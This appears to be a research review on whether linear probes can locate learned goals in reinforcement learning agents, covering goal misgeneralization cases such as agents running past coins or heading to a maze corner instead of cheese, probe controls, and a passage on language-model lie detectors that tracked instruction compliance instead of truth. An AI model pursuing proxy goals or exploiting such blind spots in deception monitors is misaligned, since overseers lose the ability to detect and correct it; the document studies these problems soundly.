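# Limits of linear probing for locating learned goals in reinforcement learning agents

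## Learned goals, goal misgeneralization and linear probes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. A system trained this way sometimes competently pursues something its designers did not intend, and its behaviour during training may not reveal this. Some researchers have therefore looked for goals inside the trained neural network. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. It is hard to say whether such a probe can find a goal, partly because "the goal" can mean several things.

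### Agents, rewards and activations

An agent is a system that acts in an environment, such as a program that steers a mouse through a maze. At each step it receives an observation, often just the picture on the screen, and picks an action. Its policy is the function from observations to actions, here a neural network. Some agents also keep a memory between steps, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes in its general definition as an internal state that each new observation updates.

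The reward is a single number that arrives after each action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual description: "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." This is a fair description of the training problem, but only a hypothesis about the trained network. Reward changes the network's weights during training, but the network usually runs without reward afterwards, so what it steers towards then has to be determined empirically.

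Many agents have both a policy and an output that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. In "actor-critic" training, the critic produces these estimates and the actor (the policy) learns from them.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns an observation into an action. The activations of one layer at one moment form a list, or vector, h. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze-solving network in which one layer, about halfway through, has 32,768 activations, arranged as 128 channels of 16 by 16.

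### Goal misgeneralization

A learned goal is whatever a trained agent competently pursues. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presents the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. It calls the reward the designers trained on the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to be maximising the behavioural objective. One agent trained in mazes that always had the cheese in the top right corner, and it kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

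Two other failures look similar to goal misgeneralization. An agent that gets stuck or acts aimlessly in new conditions has lost its abilities, so the failure isn't due to a wrong goal. An agent that exploits a badly written reward is doing what it was rewarded for in training, whereas in goal misgeneralization the reward was correct and the agent scores poorly on it.

Behaviour in training cannot reveal goal misgeneralization, because two goals can call for the same actions on every level the agent has seen. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's weights can both do well in training and still differ at test, and that chance and the learning method's built-in biases determine which one training finds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as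 non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true goal ("go to the cheese"). Such a level gives no training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy.

A few training levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough to prevent a policy from learning the proxy. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the goals, a policy that fails completely on those levels loses at most α in average reward. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may therefore produce a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. An observer who knew which rare levels to watch could still detect the difference, but they would already have to have guessed the proxy.

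Test behaviour can rule out some goals, but several usually fit the same actions. An agent that keeps missing a target may also simply be unable to reach it, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. These limits are why researchers are interested in examining agents' internals.

An agent that appears to have learned the wrong goal may not contain a representation of that goal for a probe to find. The definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues use requires only that the agent's behaviour look like good play for some task, not that the agent represent a goal internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reserves the term "internally-represented goals" for cases where a policy consistently selects behaviour by predicting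 whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann regard it as an open question how far policies without an explicit model of the world do this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) went further and held that nobody could yet show conclusively that the known examples of misgeneralization involve a learned goal.

A mouse agent that ends up in the top right corner of a maze might represent that corner as a destination, or it might just have a disposition to go up and right. In the second case, there is no "corner goal" variable to find. Psychologists face the same problem with rats. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes their standard test, in which experimenters move the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, its behaviour depended on a representation of the outcome.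 If it keeps going there, the run was a habit.

### Four kinds of goal-relevant information

Suppose a mouse agent was trained with cheese in the top right corner. It now stands at a junction, and the cheese is in the bottom right. One corridor leads up, toward the corner, and the other leads right, toward the cheese. At least four pieces of information bear on the agent's goal, and an experimenter would have to get the correct answers for each from a different source.

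| Information | At the junction | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Where a candidate target is | The cheese is in the bottom right | The maze itself |
| Which target the agent is pursuing | The corner | Where the agent goes, in mazes that separate cheese from corner |
| How outcomes are valued | Reaching the corner promises high reward | The critic's output, or choices between outcomes |
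| The plan | Up, up, then right | The agent's later moves |

Real agents can represent or value one thing and pursue another. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese in a network that sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. In one of the agents Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor ran past the spot to which the critic assigned the highest value. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied plans in an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They labeled each square on the board with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Researchers can only fill in those labels after the episode is over.

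An agent can encode a coin's position even when the coin plays no part in its goal. Suppose a platform game has one coin at horizontal position c and a wall at the end of the level at position e. One layer of the agent's network holds only these two numbers, h = (c, e), and the rest of the policy runs towards the point m × c + (1 − m) × e, where training fixes the constant m. The agent chases the coin if m = 1 and runs to the end of the level regardless of where the coin is if m = 0. If the coin is against the end wall in every training level, then c = e and the agent runs to the same point for any m, so the training reward does not depend on m.

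A probe for the coin's position is perfectly accurate on every one of these agents, since the weights (1, 0) return c. But this doesn't locate m, which encodes the goal. Because m is the same on every input, an experimenter has no varying label to train a probe on. Probing for which target the agent is pursuing only makes sense if the agent switches between targets, or if one compares several agents. On the training levels, the weights (0, 1) also predict the coin's position perfectly, so a probe fitted there may be using the wall's position instead. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs data in which the coin and the wall move independently.

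Real networks carry plenty of information that their tasks do not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that, on language tasks, probes for a linguistic property scored about the same whether or not the task required that property.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image classifiers, and suggested thinking of probes as thermometers that one sticks into many parts of a network without disturbing it. Each class the probe can choose has its own weight vector w and its own constant b, and the probe computes

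score = w · h + b

where w · h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. For a quantity such as a coordinate, the weighted sum itself serves as the prediction.

To train a probe, an experimenter runs the agent, saves h at many moments, labels each one correctly, and fits w and b to predict the labels. The agent's weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so it has no bad local optima and the fitting procedure is rarely the cause of a poor score. The experimenter tests the probe on data it was not fitted to. Bush and colleagues fitted their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels. Their smallest probe takes the 32 activations for one square as input and has five output classes, so it has 160 weights, too few to memorise much.

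They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation. This observation baseline is very important for agents because the image already shows where the cheese is. If a linear probe on the agent's input does as well as one on its activations, the result provides no evidence about the agent's own computation.

The weight vector w also gives a direction for steering. Adding w to h raises the score of its class by w · w, the squared length of w. Bush and colleagues added the vector for a chosen class at chosen squares and checked whether the agent changed its route to match. Another edit removes the component of h along w, so that the weighted sum w · h no longer varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove that the agent didn't use the information, since the network may hold another copy. In the toy platform game, adding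 1 to c moves the point the agent runs to by exactly m, so this edit measures m, which the probe missed.

### Decodable, linear, distributed, used

Writers on goals in neural networks often confuse four properties. Information is *decodable* if some readout, however complicated, can predict it from the activations better than one could without them. It is *linearly decodable* if a weighted sum of the activations is enough. It is *distributed* if many units carry it at once. The agent *uses* it if changing it changes the agent's behaviour in the way one would expect from its meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) places such claims on a six-level scale; a successful probe supports a claim near the lower end, and a claim of causal use needs an intervention.

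It is especially important to distinguish distributed representations from nonlinear ones, because a distributed representation can still be linear. Suppose two units encode the coin's position x and an enemy's position y, with the first unit holding x + y and the second x − y. If x = 3 and y = 1, the units' values are 4 and 2. Neither value alone determines the coin's position. The first unit would also be 4 if x = 1 and y = 3, for example. But half the sum of the two units is always x, so a linear probe with weights (½, ½) makes no errors even though there is no single "coin neuron". Apart from a change of scale, Shi and colleagues get the same result by rotating a two-neuron code by 45 degrees, so that every neuron responds to both features and no information is lost. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space,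 and a direction can involve any number of units.

Conversely, a linear probe can fail to detect information held in a single unit. Suppose the unit's activation is the agent's horizontal position, uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and the probe must classify whether the agent is in the middle third of the screen. A two-class linear probe on one number has a single threshold, so it can cut off one end of the screen but not both. Its best accuracy is two thirds, the same as always answering "no". A linear probe on the squared activation would classify every position correctly.

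According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers commonly take a low probe score to mean that the property is absent. The one-unit case shows why that inference fails. Shi and colleagues give another example, in which one unit holds the difference between two rarely active features. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, while a readout that clips negative values to zero explains nearly all of it. But a weighted sum with a yes-or-no threshold would detect either feature almost as well, so whether the code counts as nonlinear depends partly on how one scores the probe.

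Mini and colleagues call the maze network's goal representations "redundant, distributed", which describes how many channels carry the cheese's location. This is not evidence for or against the location being readable with a weighted sum.

When the intended goal and a plausible proxy require different behavior, does some weighted sum of an agent's activations predict which one it will pursue better than a weighted sum of its observations does? Does changing the sum of activations redirect the agent? If the weighted sum fails, does a nonlinear readout succeed, or was the information never in those activations?

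## What a linear probe's success or failure can prove

A linear probe can fail even when the activations encode the goal, and it can succeed by reading information that any network given the same input would contain. We can establish much of this with small examples before examining a real agent.

### Failure concerns one layer and one label

Suppose one layer of an agent has two units, a and b, which are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Unit a might encode the colour of the walls, and unit b whether a door is open. The agent seeks the coin when the product ab is +1 and heads for the corner when it is −1, so the two activations together determine the goal. The last two columns of this table show units p and q in a later layer.

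| a | b | ab | Goal | p = max(0, a + b) | q = max(0, −a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Coin | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Corner | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Corner | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Coin | 0 | 2 |

A linear probe on a and b computes a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "coin" if the score is positive. Whatever the weights are,

s(+1, +1) + s(−1, −1) = 2c = s(+1, −1) + s(−1, +1)

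because the a and b terms cancel within each pair. A perfect probe would need positive scores on the left and negative scores on the right, and then the two sums could not be equal. So every linear probe gets at least one of the four cases wrong. Three out of four is possible: the score a + b − 1 fails only when both units are −1.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, doesn't find even that solution. It minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 for the coin and −1 for the corner. By the equation above, ys averages to zero over the four cases for any choice of weights. Because the loss is strictly convex in ys, its average is at least log 2, its value at zero, and only a probe that scores zero in all four cases reaches that minimum. The fitted probe therefore has weights of zero and gives each goal a probability of one half. Finite samples rarely balance the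 four cases exactly, which makes accuracy erratic. If one case is slightly overrepresented, accuracy falls to about 25%, and if one is slightly underrepresented, it rises to about 75%. The predicted probabilities barely change, so log loss is a safer score than accuracy here.

A probe given ab as an extra input makes no errors, and polynomial probes routinely include such products. The agent's own later layer can also make ab available to a linear probe. In every row of the table, p + q − 1 equals ab, so a linear probe on p and q is always right.

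The later layer cannot contain information about the goal that a and b lack, since a and b determine p and q. It only changes how easy the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of usable information, meaning what one can learn about a label with a given family of functions, such as weighted sums. With unlimited computation, a reader could learn as much about a document's topic from the encrypted version as from the plain text. Any realistic reader can learn more from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information.

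A probe's failure at the first layer is also weak evidence of what the rest of the agent can extract there. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that most steps between layers in language networks are nonlinear, so a linear probe does not accurately imitate the next layer. Units p and q, for example, can compute the product from a and b.

Policy networks usually compute each action's score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so a goal that determines the agent's action must be linearly readable there, but only in a narrow sense. If an agent always turns toward its goal at a junction with the coin on the left and the corner on the right, some weighted sum of the last layer must separate the two goals. In a maze with the sides swapped, the same weighted sum gives the opposite answer. A single probe for "coin or corner" across both mazes could therefore fail at every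 layer, even though the agent's behaviour depends on the goal in both.

The choice of label matters as much as the choice of layer, as shown by a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. Researchers first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were at most 75.0% accurate at any layer, while nonlinear ones reached 98.7%, which seemed to be good evidence that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then reached 99.6%.

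This is the product example in a real network. If a disc's owner is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn is +1 for black and −1 for white, then the disc's colour is owner × turn. The network represented the owner linearly, but the experimenters had been probing for the product. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses this linear representation. When they added the probe's directions to the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions matched the legal moves of the altered board with 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit.

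A claim that a feature is or isn't linear needs to specify the model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines linearity relative to all four.

### Success can come from random features

The later layer did not need training to make ab readable. We could replace p and q with a few dozen units of the same type, with random weights and biases. There are only four possible inputs, so if four of these units respond to them in linearly independent ways, a weighted sum of the units' outputs can reproduce any labelling of the inputs. A probe for the goal would then be perfect on an untrained layer.

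Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, make this general, building on classical results about random features. Take k quantities that one wants to decode and d random nonlinear features of the input. With probability at least 1 − δ, some set of linear readouts has a mean squared error of at most ε, once d reaches

k K² R² / (ε δ)

Here K bounds the size of each feature, and R measures how complicated the target quantities are relative to the features. The proof treats a target as an average over all possible random features, each with its own coefficient. A network with d random features samples from that average, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, as it would in an opinion poll. (Causal tests that allow arbitrarily nonlinear maps run into a related kind of triviality.)

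The theorem covers only targets smooth enough for R to be finite, and R might be enormous for a goal that depends on a long chain of reasoning about the maze. Whether networks of ordinary width are anywhere near this regime is an empirical question.

A successful probe is thus compatible with two very different representations. In one, the probed quantities account for most of what varies in the activations. In the other, they are one readout among a great many that a rich set of features happens to support. To separate these, Kutluozen and colleagues use *reverse predictivity*, which runs the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the quantities z from the activations f. The reverse probe predicts f from z with a linear map, and its score is the share of the total variance in the activations that it explains:

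R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

where W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants. Suppose a layer has 2 units that hold the coin's coordinates and 98 that vary just as much but are uncorrelated with them. The ordinary probe is perfect, while the reverse score is 2/100.

The simulation passes two hidden coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine waves and feeds the result to a small neural network. With random weights, the network's forward fit (the ordinary probe's R², or share of variance explained) is already close to 1 at a width of about 100, matching that of a network trained to output the coordinates. But the reverse fit levels off at about 0.2 for the untrained network, compared with 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

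A network of width 1,024 trained without weight decay also had a forward fit of 1.000, but its reverse fit was only 0.78. The suggested explanation is that reading a coordinate from a direction with little variance takes large output weights, so weight decay pushes the coordinates into the dominant directions. Reverse predictivity therefore depends on how a network was trained, even among networks that all learned the task.

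The next experiment used real vision networks and cartoon scenes of four people and two animals at known positions. Linear probes recovered the positions with an R² of 0.91 from the pretrained network DINOv3-B/16 and 0.66 from the same architecture with random weights. So at this width, 768 activations, random features do not fully explain the probe's accuracy. The reverse scores were 0.19 for the pretrained network and 0.02 for the random one. Six pretrained vision transformers all had higher reverse scores than their untrained counterparts, but none came close to the trained network in the simulation.

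The researchers also drew every scene in two styles, one underwater and one Western, and tested probes trained on one style with scenes in the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. The pretrained network still had the higher correlation after the change of style, an advantage that is hard to attribute to random features.

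A low reverse score does not show that a quantity is missing or badly encoded because, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge, a faithful encoding along a curve also scores low. Suppose two units hold the cosine and sine of the direction an agent is facing. Together they specify the direction perfectly, but a linear map from the angle to the two units explains only 3/π², or about 30%, of their variance. High scores can mislead too. On images of a single object against a plain background, untrained versions of DINOv3 scored far higher than the pretrained one (0.61 against 0.09 on one dataset), apparently because their representations stayed close to the pixels, where the object's position and colour already account for much of the variation.

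Reverse predictivity has a further weakness when applied to goals. Whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the corner is a single bit of information, and the network also has to process walls, enemies and the agent's own position. Even a perfectly clean goal direction would probably account for little of the network's variance, so the agent would score low. Reverse predictivity shows what dominates a layer, but the transfer test seems more useful for goals, since a probe that has found the goal should keep working when the scenery changes.

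### Labels that fit two goals

When two features nearly always coincide in the training frames, a probe can score well by tracking the wrong one. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for the coin's position on frames in which the coin touches the right-hand wall 99% of the time. A probe that tracks the wall is right in 99% of those frames, and in 99% of held-out frames from the same kind of levels. Only the remaining 1% of frames distinguish it from a probe that tracks the coin. On levels that place the coin away from the wall, the wall probe is always wrong.

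A more powerful probe doesn't fix this, because it can keep tracking the wall and memorise the 100 exceptions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains why fitting tends to produce this result. Logistic regression on separable data converges on the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin, and a feature with large variance needs only small weights. If the wall's signal is five times as large as the coin's, the probe needs a fifth of the weight to use it, so the squared weight, which the fit minimises, is 25 times smaller.

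In their simulation, a misleading feature, five times larger than the correct one, agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. As they added dimensions of pure noise, the ordinary probe classified most examples by the misleading feature and used the noise to fit the exceptions. Its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Whitening, which rescales and decorrelates the activations so that every direction has equal variance, helps. With fewer noise dimensions than examples, whitened probes were almost perfect on data where the misleading feature was no longer informative. But whitening needs some exceptions in the training data, and the training levels of the toy platform game had none.

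Linear probes often pick up features that merely correlate with their target. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on an image classifier to detect 148 kinds of object. For each object, they then trained a second probe without any images of it, using as positives only images that the first probe had wrongly accepted. The second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

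A probe can also mislead when a feature never varies in its training data. In the toy agent, suppose the door is open in every training frame, so that b is always +1. Then a and ab are the same label, and a probe for the wall colour a may partly pick up the goal ab if the layer represents both. When the door is closed, a and ab have opposite values. In a small trained network studied in *Compressed Computation* (2025), the readout for such a combination needed much larger weights than the readout for the basic feature. A probe with a penalty on its weights would therefore favour the basic feature. This evidence comes from one toy model, and the preference helps only when the experimenter wants the basic feature.

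### What each control rules out

The easiest control to run is the observation baseline, a probe on the raw input. In the cartoon scenes of Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than probes on any of the pretrained networks. The networks' high forward scores are therefore no evidence that they had to compute the positions.

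However, subtracting the baseline's score can hide information that the baseline lacks. Suppose an agent must pursue the coin or the corner depending on a cue. In 90% of levels the cue is visible in the current frame, and in the other 10% the agent saw it earlier and must remember it. One layer holds only the remembered cues. A probe on that layer gets 55% right, counting lucky guesses, while a probe on the frame gets 95%. The difference of −40 points suggests that the layer is useless. Hewitt and colleagues recommend fitting a probe to the baseline and the activations together, and comparing it with a probe on the baseline alone. This gives 100% against 95%, because the layer supplies the cues missing from the frame. When they applied this method to the language model RoBERTa, they found that information about parts of speech beyond what the word itself gives away persisted into deep layers.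 Plain subtraction had suggested that it decayed.

An observation baseline cannot catch the random-feature problem. If the wall colour and the door are both visible, a linear probe on the frame may be at chance for ab while a probe on a later layer is perfect, without any learning. The control is to probe an untrained network, with the same architecture and fresh random weights, on the same frames. Untrained networks often do surprisingly well. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained classifier of handwritten digits, its random features cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The comparison also depends on how the probe is fitted. In the cartoon scenes, the untrained network's R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a tuned one, because its activations varied much less and the fixed penalty suppressed them. Using the fixed penalty for this control would have doubled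 the apparent effect of training.

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by comparing probes on two tasks. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The paper calls the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's *selectivity*.

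| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but over 20 points higher on the meaningless one, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Similarly, in the product example, a nonlinear probe that reads ab from a and b may have done the multiplication itself. A linear probe on an untrained network in the same study still reached 96.3% accuracy on the real task, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

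For an agent, the equivalent of a word is anything the probe could use to memorise labels, such as the level or the agent's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build such controls for language models, where a probe could use a state's position in the text. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position predicts the labels as well as before and nothing else in the state helps. In an agent, one could shuffle goal labels among levels with the same layout. Testing on levels the probe has never seen already prevents it from using memorised labels for whole levels, though it could still use layouts or positions that recur.

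Ideally, control probes score no better than chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even scored at least 99.97%, while controls with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. Intermediate control scores are harder to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels like Hewitt and Liang's create an unnatural task that a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore best treated as a warning sign, without giving much weight to its exact value.

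None of these controls would reveal that the probe tracks the wall. The wall's position may be hard to read from the raw frame and poorly represented in an untrained network, and a probe that tracks it is no better than other probes at memorising random labels. Only data in which the candidates do not vary together can reveal the problem.

Lie detectors for language models, which are mostly linear probes, show how much difference this makes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) scored them by how reliably they rank true answers above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. One detector scored 0.906 when the model played characters with false beliefs. The researchers suspected that it tracked whether the model was following instructions, so they built questions on which truth and compliance conflict. For example,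 they asked for a sum in square brackets and paired a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. The detector's score fell to 0.032, which showed that it had been tracking compliance almost perfectly.

Another linear probe, trained on data that included cases where instructions demanded a false answer, scored 1.000 on the same test. Truth was therefore linearly readable, and the earlier detector missed it because of its training data. An experimenter who saw only the earlier score of 0.032 might have blamed the failure on the probe being linear.

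Such tests cover only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. On a different model, one of the older detectors was nearly perfect on all three conflicts that von Klinski and colleagues built, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers both appeared under instructions for a character with false beliefs. They concluded that other confounding factors probably remain undiscovered.

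## What behaviour reveals about learned goals

Probing for the target an agent is pursuing requires levels that put the candidate targets in different places and a record of where the agent went in each level. Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments that provide both. They trained agents on levels where pursuing a proxy worked almost as well as pursuing the intended goal, then changed the levels so that it no longer did.

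### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

The games come from Procgen, a suite that generates levels at random. The agents saw only pixels, had no memory and trained on 100,000 levels each, so they could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, against a wall | Coin anywhere reachable | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
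| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red line, placed at random | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

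An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had seen coins only at the end of the level missed visible coins less often than this baseline implies, so the coin apparently still influenced it somewhat.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The maze agent needed more variety. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a region at the top right, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed to remove a proxy evidently differs from case to case.

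Running to the end of a CoinRun level is consistent with at least two proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". However, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and its output was about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

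This matters for probing because the actor and critic share most of their network. A probe on the shared layers could find the wall's position even if only the critic's estimates depended on that position, and the experimenter could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the wall was the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether behaviour can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. Their method compares a path's probability under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of "devices", which react only to the square in front of them. They applied it to scripted paths on a 20 by 20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route was more than ten times as probable under the device mixture. The method needs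 a list of every goal the agent might have, which was easy to make here because each square was a candidate. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

### Colour, shape or colour channel

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) showed that many agents trained in the same way as the one that chose the yellow gem over the red line had not learned to seek yellow things, although that agent's choice seems to suggest this goal.

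Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler, five-by-five maze with no dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours. This cut training from 40 GPU hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. In a typical experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels, and each played 1,000 test levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

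Most of the 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many preferred the line. Whether an agent seeks yellow or seeks lines, it should have made the same choice both times.

The explanation lies in how the image reaches the network, which is as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

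| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel and earn the same reward. Suppose it uses the green channel. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it detects only the gem, because the red line has no green in it, and goes there. This looks like a preference for colour. Given a yellow gem and a green line, it detects both, and the line has the shape it was trained on. If it goes to the line, this looks like a preference for shape. An agent that uses the red channel does the reverse.

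Agents trained on black backgrounds partly supported this. Given a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they had learned to use both channels. But how strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for only 56% of the variance in its preference for the gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which doesn't fit an agent that uses only the green channel.

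Training also produced rare outliers by chance. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A label based on one agent's behaviour therefore may not hold for another agent trained the same way.

Suppose an experimenter trains a probe to predict the position of "the yellow object the agent is pursuing", using levels with a yellow gem and a red line. If the agent relies on the green channel, the probe could be perfect, because the yellow object is the only thing visible in that channel. On levels with a green line, the same label would often be wrong, and the experimenter might blame the probe. The Othello probes failed for a similar reason, since the experimenters labelled pieces "black" and "white" while the network used "mine" and "yours". The mismatch is harder to anticipate with a colour channel, because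 hardly anyone would list "bright in the green channel" as a candidate goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything more meaningful, and they expect that more complex agents would have real preferences between colour and shape.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a good deal of order in how agents behave in new environments. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a different object. This produced 108 agents, and further training pipelines that included an unrewarded distractor object brought the total to 298. They tested each agent for 100 episodes in each of 276 environments, one for every pair of objects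 that could be made from four colours and six shapes.

Brown and Young first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict the agent's preferences in the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of these pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between the objects in such pairs.

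Shape influenced these choices more than colour did. The maze with a yellow line suggested the opposite, so neither result supports a general rule about what networks attend to. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature.

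To predict such effects, Brown and Young model each agent with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulate how training would change them. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. An object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's features with ones and zeros. The matrix S is the same for every agent, and describes how readily agents learn each feature and which features they confuse. If the object is alone in the maze, the modelled agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Simulated training adjusts w to raise this probability for the current goal, plus a bonus for randomness with weight τ. The bonus stops v from growing forever, and it settles at 1/τ. Without a distractor, each completed stage makes the smallest change to w that gives the current goal a value of 1/τ.

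A small example with three features reproduces the main regularities. The features are not confused with one another and are learned at equal speeds, w starts at zero, and 1/τ is 1. Training on a red cross must raise the combined value of "red" and "cross" to 1, so each gets ½. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, "red" starts at ½. Training on the red cross then has to add only ½, so "red" and "cross" gain ¼ each.

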